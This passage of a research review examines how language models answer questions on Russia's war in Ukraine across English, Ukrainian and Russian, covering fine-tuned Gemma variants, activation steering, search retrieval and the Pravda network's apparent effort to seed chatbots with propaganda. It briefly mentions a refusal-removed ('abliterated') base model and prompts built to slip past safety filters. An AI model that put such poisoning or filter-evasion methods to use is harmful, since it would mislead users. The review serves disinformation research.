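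Choenni and colleagues trained models in Russian, but they measured cultural values, not opinions about Russia or the war. Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains a model's political views in English and then tests them in Russian.

### Four related models in three languages

The nearest substitute is *Friend or Foe?* (June 2026), in which Anna Kamińska and Tetiana Klynina compared models that other people had fine-tuned. They tested Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and three fine-tuned versions of it: Lapa, made by Ukrainian volunteers; MamayLM, made for Ukrainian users by the Bulgarian institute INSAIT; and Saiga, made for Russian speakers.

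The results have some practical importance in Ukraine. Lviv Polytechnic, one of the universities behind Lapa, expects state services, schools and media to build on the model. INSAIT counts more than 54,000 downloads of MamayLM's first Gemma 3 version. Ukraine's digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar have also chosen Gemma 3 as the basis for a national model, according to razomua.media's *Google's Gemma 3 to serve as the foundation for a Ukrainian LLM*.

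Kamińska and Klynina wrote ten questions about contested narratives, including whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, whether the 2014 revolution was an American-organised coup, whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", and whether the atrocities in Bucha happened. For each question, the model had to divide 100% between a position that the researchers consider factual and the Russian government's position.

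Four models each answered ten questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with two styles of prompt, giving 240 scores. The analytical prompt told the model to act as a neutral historian, list and rank the arguments for each side, and not balance the lists if the evidence was one-sided. The conversational prompt asked for about three sentences on each position. Both prompts ended by asking for the percentages.

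The clearest results come from the analytical prompt in Russian. The paper reports each model's deviation from the four-model average, which for this prompt is (50.5 + 70 + 77.5 + 78) / 4 = 69.

| Model | Mean support for the factual position | Deviation per question | Sum over ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapa | 50.5% | −18.5 | −185 |
| Gemma 3 | 70% | +1 | +10 |
| MamayLM | 77.5% | +8.5 | +85 |
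| Saiga | 78% | +9 | +90 |

On six of the ten questions, Lapa gave more than half the probability to the Russian government's position. Its lowest score for the factual position was 30%, on the questions about the "coup" and the "Nazi regime".

Deviations work for comparing models within one language, but they cannot measure a gap between languages. If all four models had scored 20 points lower in Russian than in English, every deviation would have stayed the same. Lapa's deviations summed to −95 in English, −120 in Ukrainian and −185 in Russian. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that Lapa was further from the factual position in Ukrainian than in English, and further still in Russian, but the sums show only that it was further from the other models.

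Subtracting one model's deviation from another's does give a usable result, because the average cancels out.

| Prompt language | Lapa, sum | Saiga, sum | Saiga's lead per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −95 | +55 | 15 points |
| Ukrainian | −120 | +70 | 19 points |
| Russian | −185 | +90 | 27.5 points |

Saiga's lead was almost twice as large in Russian as in English. If fine-tuning had shifted each model by the same amount in every language, the lead would have been the same in all three rows, so the effect of fine-tuning depended on the language for these models and questions. The calculation does not show whether the effect varied by language for Lapa, Saiga or both.

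When asked in Russian about the "Nazi regime", Saiga scored 95% and Lapa 30%. That question accounts for 65 points of Saiga's total lead of 275. Without it, Saiga would still lead by an average of about 23 points per question.

The two models listed much the same facts on that question, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far right. Saiga called the Russian government's arguments propaganda before giving its percentages, while Lapa presented the same arguments as legitimate counterarguments. Smirnov similarly found that two ChatGPT answers shared their basic facts but differed in their evaluation.

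The models disagreed less about well-documented events. Lapa gave the factual position on Bucha at least 60% in every language and both styles. On the annexation of Crimea, all four models gave exactly 75% in Russian with the analytical prompt. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that extensive legal documentation outweighed the effects of fine-tuning. But two of the four models produced the same answer word for word, which is surprising for separately trained models and could mean that someone ran one model twice by mistake.

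#### The style of the prompt changed the results

On the same ten topics in Russian, switching to the conversational prompt lowered MamayLM's sum from +85 to −3.75 and raised Gemma's from +10 to +61.25. This moved MamayLM from well above the average to just below it.

Gemma's answer about national identity changed most clearly. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation or "one people" with Russians, it gave the factual position, that they are a distinct nation, 35% under the analytical prompt and 75% under the conversational one. In the analytical answer, Gemma listed seven arguments for a distinct nation and six against and wrote that the evidence for a distinct nation was significantly stronger, but still gave that position the lower percentage.

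Kamińska and Klynina take this as a sign that analytical prompts can separate a model's reasoning from its conclusion. A simpler explanation is that Gemma may have attached the percentages to the wrong positions. If the correct figure is 65%, Gemma's average in the table above should be 73% instead of 70%. Either way, the final number is a poor guide to what a user would have read. Forcing the model to choose adds to the problem, as it does in other tests of this kind.

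The models answered each question five times with randomness switched off, and the scores were identical every time. The repeats confirm that the procedure is reproducible, but they don't show how the models would respond to slightly different wording, and they don't increase the sample beyond ten questions per condition.

### Does the Ukrainian model really resist Russian narratives least?

Kamińska and Klynina call their main finding a "Fine-Tuning Paradox" because Lapa, a Ukrainian-oriented model, resisted Russian narratives least, and Saiga, a Russian-oriented one, resisted them most. This description leaves out a second Ukrainian-oriented model, MamayLM, which the paper mostly calls the "Bulgarian" variant because its developers work in Bulgaria.

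INSAIT's *MamayLM v1.0* describes a Ukrainian model trained on 81 billion tokens of Ukrainian and English text, including Ukrainian news and Wikipedia. INSAIT also added questions and answers about Ukrainian history and culture generated by a larger model. In Russian with the analytical prompt, MamayLM scored half a point below Saiga, which put it well above Gemma. Lapa, the other Ukrainian-oriented model, scored well below Gemma, so its low score is specific to Lapa and not a general effect of Ukrainian fine-tuning.

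Calling Saiga "Russian-oriented" can also mislead. Gusev's *Saiga*, the developer's list of the models, describes them as "Russian fine-tunes of different base LLMs", which refers to their language, not their politics. The training examples may have come from an American model. According to prog.world's *How to (Quickly) Make a Russian Local ChatGPT*, a Russian chatbot project that appears to be Saiga's forerunner used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate about 30,000 examples. If the current Saiga still relies on such data, its rejection of the Kremlin's account is not very surprising.

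#### Did the developers' data cause Lapa's low scores?

Kamińska and Klynina, who did not examine the training data, suggest that Lapa was trained mostly on literary, cultural and everyday Ukrainian text, and so had little exposure to political arguments. But the project's leader, Yuriy Paniv, says in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3* that protection against Russian propaganda was at the top of the team's priorities.

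The team started with false narratives and rebuttals collected by VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, and used other models to generate more such pairs. It trained a classifier on this material to recognise propaganda, then used the classifier to remove such text from the roughly 35 billion tokens it used to continue Gemma's pretraining. It also taught Lapa to answer questions about the narratives with facts.

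Paniv says tests confirmed that Lapa handles disinformation well, and the model's page, Lapa LLM's *lapa v0.1.3 instruct*, makes the same claim. Neither gives the scores or the language of the tests. If the team tested only in Ukrainian, Lapa could have passed and still performed poorly in Russian. But in *Friend or Foe?*, Lapa was below the four-model average in Ukrainian and English as well as Russian.

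The version may also matter. The only changes listed for version 0.1.3 are "alignment fixes" and a software test, and Kamińska and Klynina do not say which version they used.

Filtering could conceivably have backfired, because articles that refute a false claim usually repeat it, and a classifier might remove some of them along with the propaganda. Nobody has reported testing this, but the team has published its data and methods, so other researchers could check what the filter removed.

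Another possible cause is the way Lapa splits text into tokens. The team replaced 80,000 of Gemma's roughly 250,000 tokens with Ukrainian ones, so Ukrainian text takes a third fewer tokens. If many of the discarded tokens were Russian, Lapa would split Russian text into smaller and less familiar pieces. Running the same Russian articles through both models' tokenizers would show whether this happened.

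A weaker command of Russian could produce scores like Lapa's. Kamińska and Klynina argue that Lapa is not simply cautious, because 30% and 40% are not moderate scores. But a model that judged the arguments unreliably might well give some scores of 30% and others of 75%, and average about 50%.

#### The starting points were different

A fair comparison would start every fine-tuned model from the same version of Gemma. Google publishes Gemma 3 as a pretrained model and as a chat version it has already fine-tuned. Lapa began as the pretrained model, according to *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). Saiga and the smaller, 4-billion-parameter MamayLM each began as a chat version.

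If the 12-billion-parameter MamayLM also inherited Google's chat training, then both models that scored above Gemma had that training, and Lapa, which scored below Gemma, did not. Lapa's answers could then reflect the lack of Google's fine-tuning more than anything the Ukrainian team added. This is an inference from the models' origins, but it fits Bladon and Bent's conclusion that geopolitical bias mostly begins after pretraining.

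Saiga was built from an "abliterated" Gemma, one altered to stop it refusing requests, according to a hosting service's description of the model, *IlyaGusev/saiga_gemma3_12b*. The difference between Saiga and ordinary Gemma therefore reflects both that alteration and the Russian fine-tuning. Removing refusals may itself make a model more willing to call a claim propaganda.

The Ukrainian grammar study avoids these problems by comparing each adapted model, under identical settings, with the exact version its developers started from. It tests Lapa's pretrained version against Gemma's, and the small MamayLM against the small chat version of Gemma. A political audit could do the same. Models without chat training often ignore instructions, so the pretrained pair would need a different format, such as comparing the probabilities that each model assigns to the two positions.

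### Can steering correct one language?

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its parameters. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a political direction found in English text also works in other languages.

The study first tested seven open-weight models on the Political Compass in 14 languages, including Russian, using eleven phrasings of the instruction in each language. On the social axis, all but the smallest Qwen model gave significantly different results in Russian and English. On the economic axis, only two models did, both from the Aya family.

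The social difference was very consistent across phrasings, though not necessarily large. In five of the six models, the reported significance level is about the lowest possible when comparing eleven scores with eleven others, which means that all the Russian scores lay on the same side of all the English ones. English answers were generally among the most libertarian, so the Russian ones were probably more authoritarian.

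Unlike Gurgurov and colleagues, Weeber and colleagues found few differences between languages. The choice of languages explains part of this contrast, but the tests also made different comparisons. Gurgurov and colleagues compared average positions across phrasings of the instruction, so a small, steady difference was enough to stand out. Weeber and colleagues compared answers across statements, which vary much more, so a difference had to be larger.

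To steer Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues ran 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts through it and recorded the output of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. They averaged each head's output for the two sets, and took the difference between the averages as the political direction. Then, while the model answered, they changed each of the 256 most informative heads:

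new output = old output + α × σ × v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along v, and α is the strength of the push. The main results use α = 25, which makes the push 25 times the normal variation.

The English answers shifted as intended for every phrasing. The same direction, derived from English, also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This supports the idea that the model's representation of left and right is partly shared across languages, as Weeber and colleagues' training experiment also suggests.

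But the push damaged some of the answers. The table gives the average number of the 62 statements that received no usable answer.

| Prompt language | Before steering | Steered to conservative | Steered to liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

The model failed to answer more than half of the questionnaire when steered towards liberal answers in Turkish, so its position on the map depends partly on which statements went unanswered. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that differences in the amount of training data may explain the failures, but Slovenian, which has far less text online than French, was hardly affected.

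The study did not include steering in Russian, and Llama 3.1 8B would have been a poor choice for it. Russian is not one of the eight languages the model officially supports. In the first part of the study, before any steering, the model gave no usable answer in Russian to about 29 of the 62 statements, its worst result in any language. The Aya and Qwen models would be better candidates because they officially support Russian and gave usable answers to nearly all the statements.

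Steering towards "liberal" would not necessarily change what a model writes about Crimea either, because many conservatives support Ukraine and some left-wingers oppose arming it. A more relevant direction could come from comparing Russian articles about the same events in state-controlled and independent outlets. Researchers could apply it only to Russian prompts, choose the strength that makes the answers match the English ones on some questions, and then test it on others. They would also have to check accuracy, since steering too strongly could make a model contradict the Russian government's claims even when they are true.

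This kind of steering requires access to a model's internal workings. Anyone with suitable hardware can steer Gemma or Qwen this way, but a Russian speaker using ChatGPT or Alice depends on the company to do it.

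## Does web search widen or narrow the difference?

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The chatbot decides whether a question needs a search, writes a query, reads some of the pages it finds, and bases its answer partly on them. Researchers call this retrieval. Language can then affect the answer in a second way, because a query in Russian returns different pages from a query in English.

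Web search could widen or narrow the gap between Russian and English answers. If a chatbot searches in the language of the question, its answers to Russian speakers will rest on Russian pages, and the gap may widen. If it turns every question into an English query, speakers of both languages will get answers based on much the same pages, and the gap may narrow. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reviews research that found both tendencies, with multilingual retrieval systems favouring documents in the language of the query or in languages with a lot of text.

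Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would be to ask one model the same political questions in Russian and English, with and without search. Existing studies cover parts of the process, such as which pages a search finds and how models use them.

### Russian queries find more pages that support Kremlin narratives

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, studied the pages that search engines return. They chose 20 narratives common in Russian state media, such as the claim that Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy, and wrote one slanted and one neutral query for each. Native speakers translated the queries into nine languages. In January 2024, automated browsers in six countries other than Russia sent every query to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. Trained coders read a sample of the pages in English translation and judged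 whether each one supported the narrative.

| Query language | Pages judged | Share supporting the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 248 | 36% |
| German | 257 | 21% |
| English | 226 | 20% |
| Ukrainian | 246 | 15% |
| Spanish | 240 | 14% |
| Hindi | 218 | 8% |

The 16-point difference between Russian and English is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between English and Ukrainian is small enough that it could be. Russian is therefore the outlier here, whereas Ukrainian was the outlier in Chupilkin's ratings of the war.

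Slanted queries do not explain why Russian scored higher than Ukrainian. These queries produced 59% of the Ukrainian sample, the largest share for any language, but few of the Ukrainian pages supported the narratives.

The 36% may be too high for Western chatbots, because the sample includes results from Yandex, while Gemini and Copilot search through Google and Bing. A page can also support one of these narratives without containing anything false. For example, one question was whether the United States strives for global dominance, and many people with no sympathy for Moscow would say it does.

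A chatbot that blocked known propaganda sites, such as RT and Sputnik, could still find most of the supporting pages. Tonneau and colleagues missed most of these pages when they tried to identify them with a list of propaganda sites, because mainstream outlets had published such pages too.

### What models do with state media articles

A model may find a page that favours one side and still not accept its account. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tests this with the BORDERLINES questions about disputed territories. The researchers gave four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B) the state media articles closest in meaning to each question.

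They varied whose articles the model received and whether the articles were in English or the countries' own languages. For Crimea, the four combinations would look like this, with outlets from the dataset as examples.

| Articles come from | English-language articles | Native-language articles |
|---|---|---|
| One claimant, matched to the question's language | RT for the Russian question, Ukrinform for the Ukrainian one | RIA Novosti for the Russian question, Holos Ukrainy for the Ukrainian one |
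| All claimants | RT and Ukrinform for both questions | RIA Novosti and Holos Ukrainy for both questions |

Answers differed most between languages when the models read one claimant's English-language articles. Llama and Command-R named the controlling country more than twice as often in its own language as in the other claimants' languages (a tilt of over 100%).

English articles had a stronger effect than native-language ones. The researchers suggest that state outlets argue their case more forcefully to foreigners, and that biased articles sway models' answers more when written in English. They did not measure how much each factor contributes. Giving the models the same articles in the original and in translation would help separate the two.

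Searching in English therefore does not guarantee balanced results for Russian speakers. It should help if the search finds pages from many publishers, but if most of the pages come from RT, they will not be balanced just because they are in English.

Every model gave more similar answers across languages when it drew on articles from all the claimants rather than from one, whether the articles were in English or in native languages. But using all the claimants' articles also produced the lowest agreement with the reference, which is the country that Wikipedia lists as in control. State media lowered this agreement in eight of the 16 combinations of model and articles and raised it in two. Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight. Lower agreement does not always mean a worse answer, because the reference records who controls a territory rather than who has a legal right to it.

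Including outlets from all sides does not guarantee a balance between them. Russia's outlets have about 50 times as many English pages in the dataset as Ukraine's, so the articles that best match a question about Crimea could all come from Russian outlets.

The scores are averages over disputes around the world, with no separate figure for those involving Russia. Giving a model only one government's articles is also more one-sided than an ordinary Russian search, which can include work by exiled journalists and pages from Ukrainian sites. In the search results that Tonneau and colleagues examined, nearly two-thirds of the Russian pages did not support the Kremlin narrative.

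### Chatbots with search in English, Ukrainian and Russian

*LLMs as information warriors?*, a study by researchers at the University of Bern and the Weizenbaum Institute, is the closest thing to a test of search-connected chatbots in Russian, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023 and again in May 2024, the researchers asked three chatbots 28 questions about common Russian claims, such as that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre. This table shows the share of accurate answers in 2024.

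| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini | 75% | 61% | 25% |
| Copilot | 64% | 54% | 57% |

All three did worse in Russian than in English, but false answers don't account for the whole gap. Gemini gave no relevant answer to 29% of the Russian questions.

The differences also changed quickly. Seven months earlier, Gemini's predecessor Bard had been accurate 96% of the time in Ukrainian, about 64% in English and 56% in Russian. Perplexity's accuracy in Russian had been only 4%, mostly because it had trouble writing in the language at all.

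Gemini's treatment of Kremlin claims differed more clearly between Russian and Ukrainian. It mentioned the Russian position equally often in both languages, but rebutted it every time in Ukrainian and only 44% of the time in Russian. The 44% figure probably represents four answers out of nine, so it is imprecise.

The researchers asked each question once per language in each round, so they could not tell how much the answers varied by chance. A companion study, *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), measured this variation, but only in English. In October 2023, four people separately put the same 28 questions to Perplexity, Bard and Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot). The accuracy ratings of two Bing Chat runs differed on 53% of the questions, while those of two Perplexity runs differed on 3%.

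With that much variation, Copilot's seven-point gap between English and Russian, which amounts to two questions, means very little. Gemini's 50-point gap is much harder to attribute to chance, because even if many answers change between runs, some become more accurate and others less, so the changes partly cancel out in the total.

None of this shows that search caused the gaps. In *Stochastic lies*, less than 1% of Perplexity's references were to sources directly affiliated with the Kremlin, and about 60% were to Western media and non-governmental organisations. Yet 36% of Perplexity's answers did not fully match what the researchers considered correct. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat a false claim from a Reuters article that debunks it, and leave out the debunking. The three-language study did not record sources, so it cannot show whether the chatbots used worse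 ones in Russian.

### How often do chatbots cite Russian state sources?

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, did record sources. Its investigation, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), analysed 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Each chatbot answered 15 questions about the war in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but not in Russian.

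Almost 18% of the answers cited a source linked to the Russian state, such as RT, a government ministry or a site tied to Russian intelligence. The share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for those that assumed a pro-Russian view and 24% for those that demanded evidence for one.

Language made little difference. Such sources appeared in 12 of the 60 answers in Spanish, 12 of 60 in Italian, 9 of 60 in French and 9 of 60 in German. One reason may be that chatbots often used English pages whatever the language of the question. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited the same English-language RT article each time, reposted on an Azerbaijani site.

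The result can't be assumed to hold for Russian. In the three languages that both ISD and Tonneau and colleagues studied, the share of search results supporting Kremlin narratives was 14% in Spanish, 20% in English and 21% in German. These shares differ by at most seven points, while the Russian share is 15 points above the German one. A chatbot that searches in Russian also has far more Russian state pages to choose from, and less need to use pages in English.

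Counting citations has another limitation. A chatbot may cite a Russian ministry only to report what the ministry said, and the count would miss an independent website that makes the Kremlin's argument in its own words.

### Is the Pravda network manipulating chatbots?

Some Russian propaganda may be aimed at chatbots rather than people. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish and translate material from pro-Kremlin sources. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network*, argue that its purpose is to influence what chatbots retrieve. They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims.

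Sadeghi and Blachez put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that a propagandist hoped to influence AI, but not that the network's operators shared the plan or that it worked.

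NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. In April 2025 they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 English prompts, and ran each one four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers, about 1%, used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

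Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, meaning subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only propaganda. If mass publication had influenced the models generally, Pravda links should have appeared for well-known claims too. The distribution in the table fits the data-void explanation better.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
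|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's test | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims matching Pravda articles | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The contrast is striking, but it comes from only three prompts about well-known claims, and almost all the citations came from Copilot. The chatbots also determined when to search, according to Alyukov and colleagues' methodological appendix, so a false claim repeated without a citation could have come from a search or from training.

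Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference between 33% and 5%. A test of obscure false claims measures how chatbots perform where good sources are scarce, not how often ordinary users will encounter propaganda. ISD asked about broader subjects, such as peace talks and refugees, and found only two Pravda links in the 300 answers.

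The two explanations are compatible, as the Russia-focused website Riddle points out. NewsGuard's claim concerns the network's purpose, while the data-void explanation covers when it succeeds. Alyukov and colleagues object that a network designed to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one republishes pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But republishing that broadly will also fill data voids, whether or not the network's operators look for them.

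A newer test also suggests that models do worse on obscure claims. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers at the British think tank Demos tested five models in English, German and French. The researchers used 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. About 17% of the answers endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, and 52% rejected or debunked the false claims in some way. OpenAI replied that its model in the test had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

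Material from the Pravda network can also reach chatbots through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles often cite the network's sites. In *Stochastic lies*, Perplexity cited Wikipedia more than any other source, so a chatbot could repeat a claim from the network while citing only Wikipedia.

None of these tests of the network used Russian prompts. The network may matter less in Russian, because Russian state outlets already publish the originals of much of what it translates for foreign readers. Data voids could matter more, because wartime censorship may leave a local event in an occupied town with no independent coverage from inside Russia. Exiled journalists and the Russian-language editions of Ukrainian news sites fill some of these voids, but they are more likely to cover Bucha than a minor incident.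 If data voids are the main cause, search should widen the gap between Russian and English most on obscure events that only Russian state media have covered, and least on famous ones.
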